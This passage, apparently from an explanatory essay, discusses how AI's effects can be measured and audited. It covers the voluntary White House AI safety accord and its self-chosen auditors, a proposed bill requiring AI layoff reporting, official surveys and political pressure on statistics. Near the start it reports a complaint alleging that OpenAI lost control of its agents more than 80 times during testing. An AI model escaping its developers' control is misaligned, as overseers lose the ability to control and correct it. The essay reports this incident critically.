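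According to the complaint, OpenAI also reportedly admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The admission goes against OpenAI's interest, but it comes through an opponent in a lawsuit, without a definition of losing control or the total number of tests. Eighty incidents in a thousand tests would mean something very different from 80 in ten million. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, so outsiders can't yet calculate the rate.

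### Auditors that the companies choose

An auditor with access to a developer's logs could count such incidents. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives information from the other three.

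The whole deal is voluntary. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, officials announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the deal "morally binding". The deadlines were set in December. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

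Each company therefore picks and pays its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different audits. An auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) wants rules so that careless competitors can't undercut careful ones. Both work for firms that sell audits and would gain from rules that favour established audit firms. But the accord is two pages long, so anyone can check that the definitions are missing.

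The best evidence that this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and three other economists studied 473 plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

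The accord resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. The six companies could copy the system that worked by paying into a common fund and letting a third party assign the auditors, but they would still lack the agreed measuring instrument and legal limit that Gujarat had. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest, but that evaluations which reliably measure what assessors intend remain hard to build. So an honest auditor could still approve a model because the test was poor.

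Audits can also become a formality. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of the software they use to screen job applicants. Researchers checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18. Most of the others may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether its software influences hiring decisions enough for the rule to apply. The accord names the companies it covers, so they can't exempt themselves this way, but each still decides the scope of its own audit. Readers also wouldn't learn from an audit of safety controls how many times a developer ran a benchmark before announcing the score.

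### Making employers report AI layoffs

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require publicly traded companies, some private ones and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained because of it, and how many positions they had left empty. The department would publish the totals. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

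It would fix several faults in the Challenger count. Procter & Gamble's cuts would appear as they happened, not all in the month of the announcement. It would also count, for the first time, jobs that disappear when a company doesn't replace people who leave. UPS, which gave two accounts of AI's part in its 2024 layoffs, would have to put one of them on record.

The bill would not ensure that employers give accurate reasons for layoffs. An employer that cut staff to pay for data centers could honestly say that AI was or was not the cause, and an employer that reported zero AI layoffs every quarter would be hard to contradict. New York's layoff notices are a discouraging precedent, since no employer cited AI in them in the first year.

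Facts that employers don't have to interpret would be more useful. American companies already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, and similar records settled much of the dispute over New Jersey's minimum wage. Alaska also collects each worker's occupation, but most states don't. If they all did, researchers could repeat Stanford's comparison of young workers for the whole country without ADP's permission, and nobody would have to ask employers about their motives.

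### Official surveys and developers' usage data

Governments can also ask businesses whether they use AI. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 1.2 million firms, long asked whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. By the autumn of 2025 about 10 percent said yes. The bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 17 percent. Because the bureau publishes its questions, readers could see that the wording had changed. The consultancy McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, reported 88 percent in the same year. Both figures can be right, because McKinsey surveyed managers, many of them at large companies, while the bureau's figure describes the typical American business, which has only a handful of employees.

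The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directs the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, and the Labor Department to set up a research hub, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*. These agencies have no AI product to sell, and they can compel or persuade far more employers to answer surveys than a university can.

Outside researchers can't see what people ask AI models to do, because developers such as Anthropic hold those records. Access could follow either of two existing systems. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks. In the United States, approved researchers analyse confidential census records in secure rooms, and officials inspect the results before they leave. A system like the American one could let an economist check how Anthropic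 had sorted a random sample of conversations, or test how many "accounting tasks" came from students, without publishing customers' messages.

### Costs, secrets and small firms

Reporting costs weigh more on small firms. A $2 million audit takes 0.02 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 10 percent at one with $20 million. Desai herself warns against a process too expensive for smaller developers. Large firms, though, may welcome such rules. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company needed to look responsible after the Hugging Face scandal, but stricter rules could also burden its smaller rivals.

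Disclosure rules usually limit compliance costs for smaller companies by setting a size threshold. SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tjan (2025), in *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. This leaves a gap in enforcement, because the law also bans smaller frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its civil penalty applies only to large ones. Cost is a weak objection to disclosure for benchmark results, whatever the company's size, since it takes a few minutes to write down the temperature and answer length that most published scores omit.

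Confidentiality is a better objection. Details of how a model helped with a cyberattack could help an attacker, and a list of planned layoffs could move a share price. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security information if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. Marked redactions are much more informative than unmarked omissions, because readers at least know that the evidence exists. But the developer chooses what to redact, so someone with the full text, such as a regulator or an auditor, needs to be able to compare the two versions.

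### Political pressure on official numbers

Relying on official statistics means trusting governments, which have interests of their own. A government that promotes AI would rather not see large job losses from it. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said without evidence that the figures were rigged. Large revisions are normal because some employers reply late, and career staff compile the numbers before a commissioner sees them. But McEntarfer's successor now knows that unfavorable figures can get a commissioner fired.

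In an extreme case, Argentina's government removed the official in charge of its consumer price index in 2007, and reported inflation soon fell well below what shoppers were experiencing. The government later fined private economists who published higher estimates. Alberto Cavallo, an economist then at MIT, collected prices from supermarket websites and found inflation nearly three times the official rate.

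Interference in official statistics is easier to spot when the methods are published and independent measurements exist. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes how it draws its sample and the size of every revision, so outsiders would notice if the revisions began to run in one direction. ADP's payroll records and the Challenger layoff count would be worth keeping as independent checks even if the Labor Department started its own count of AI layoffs.
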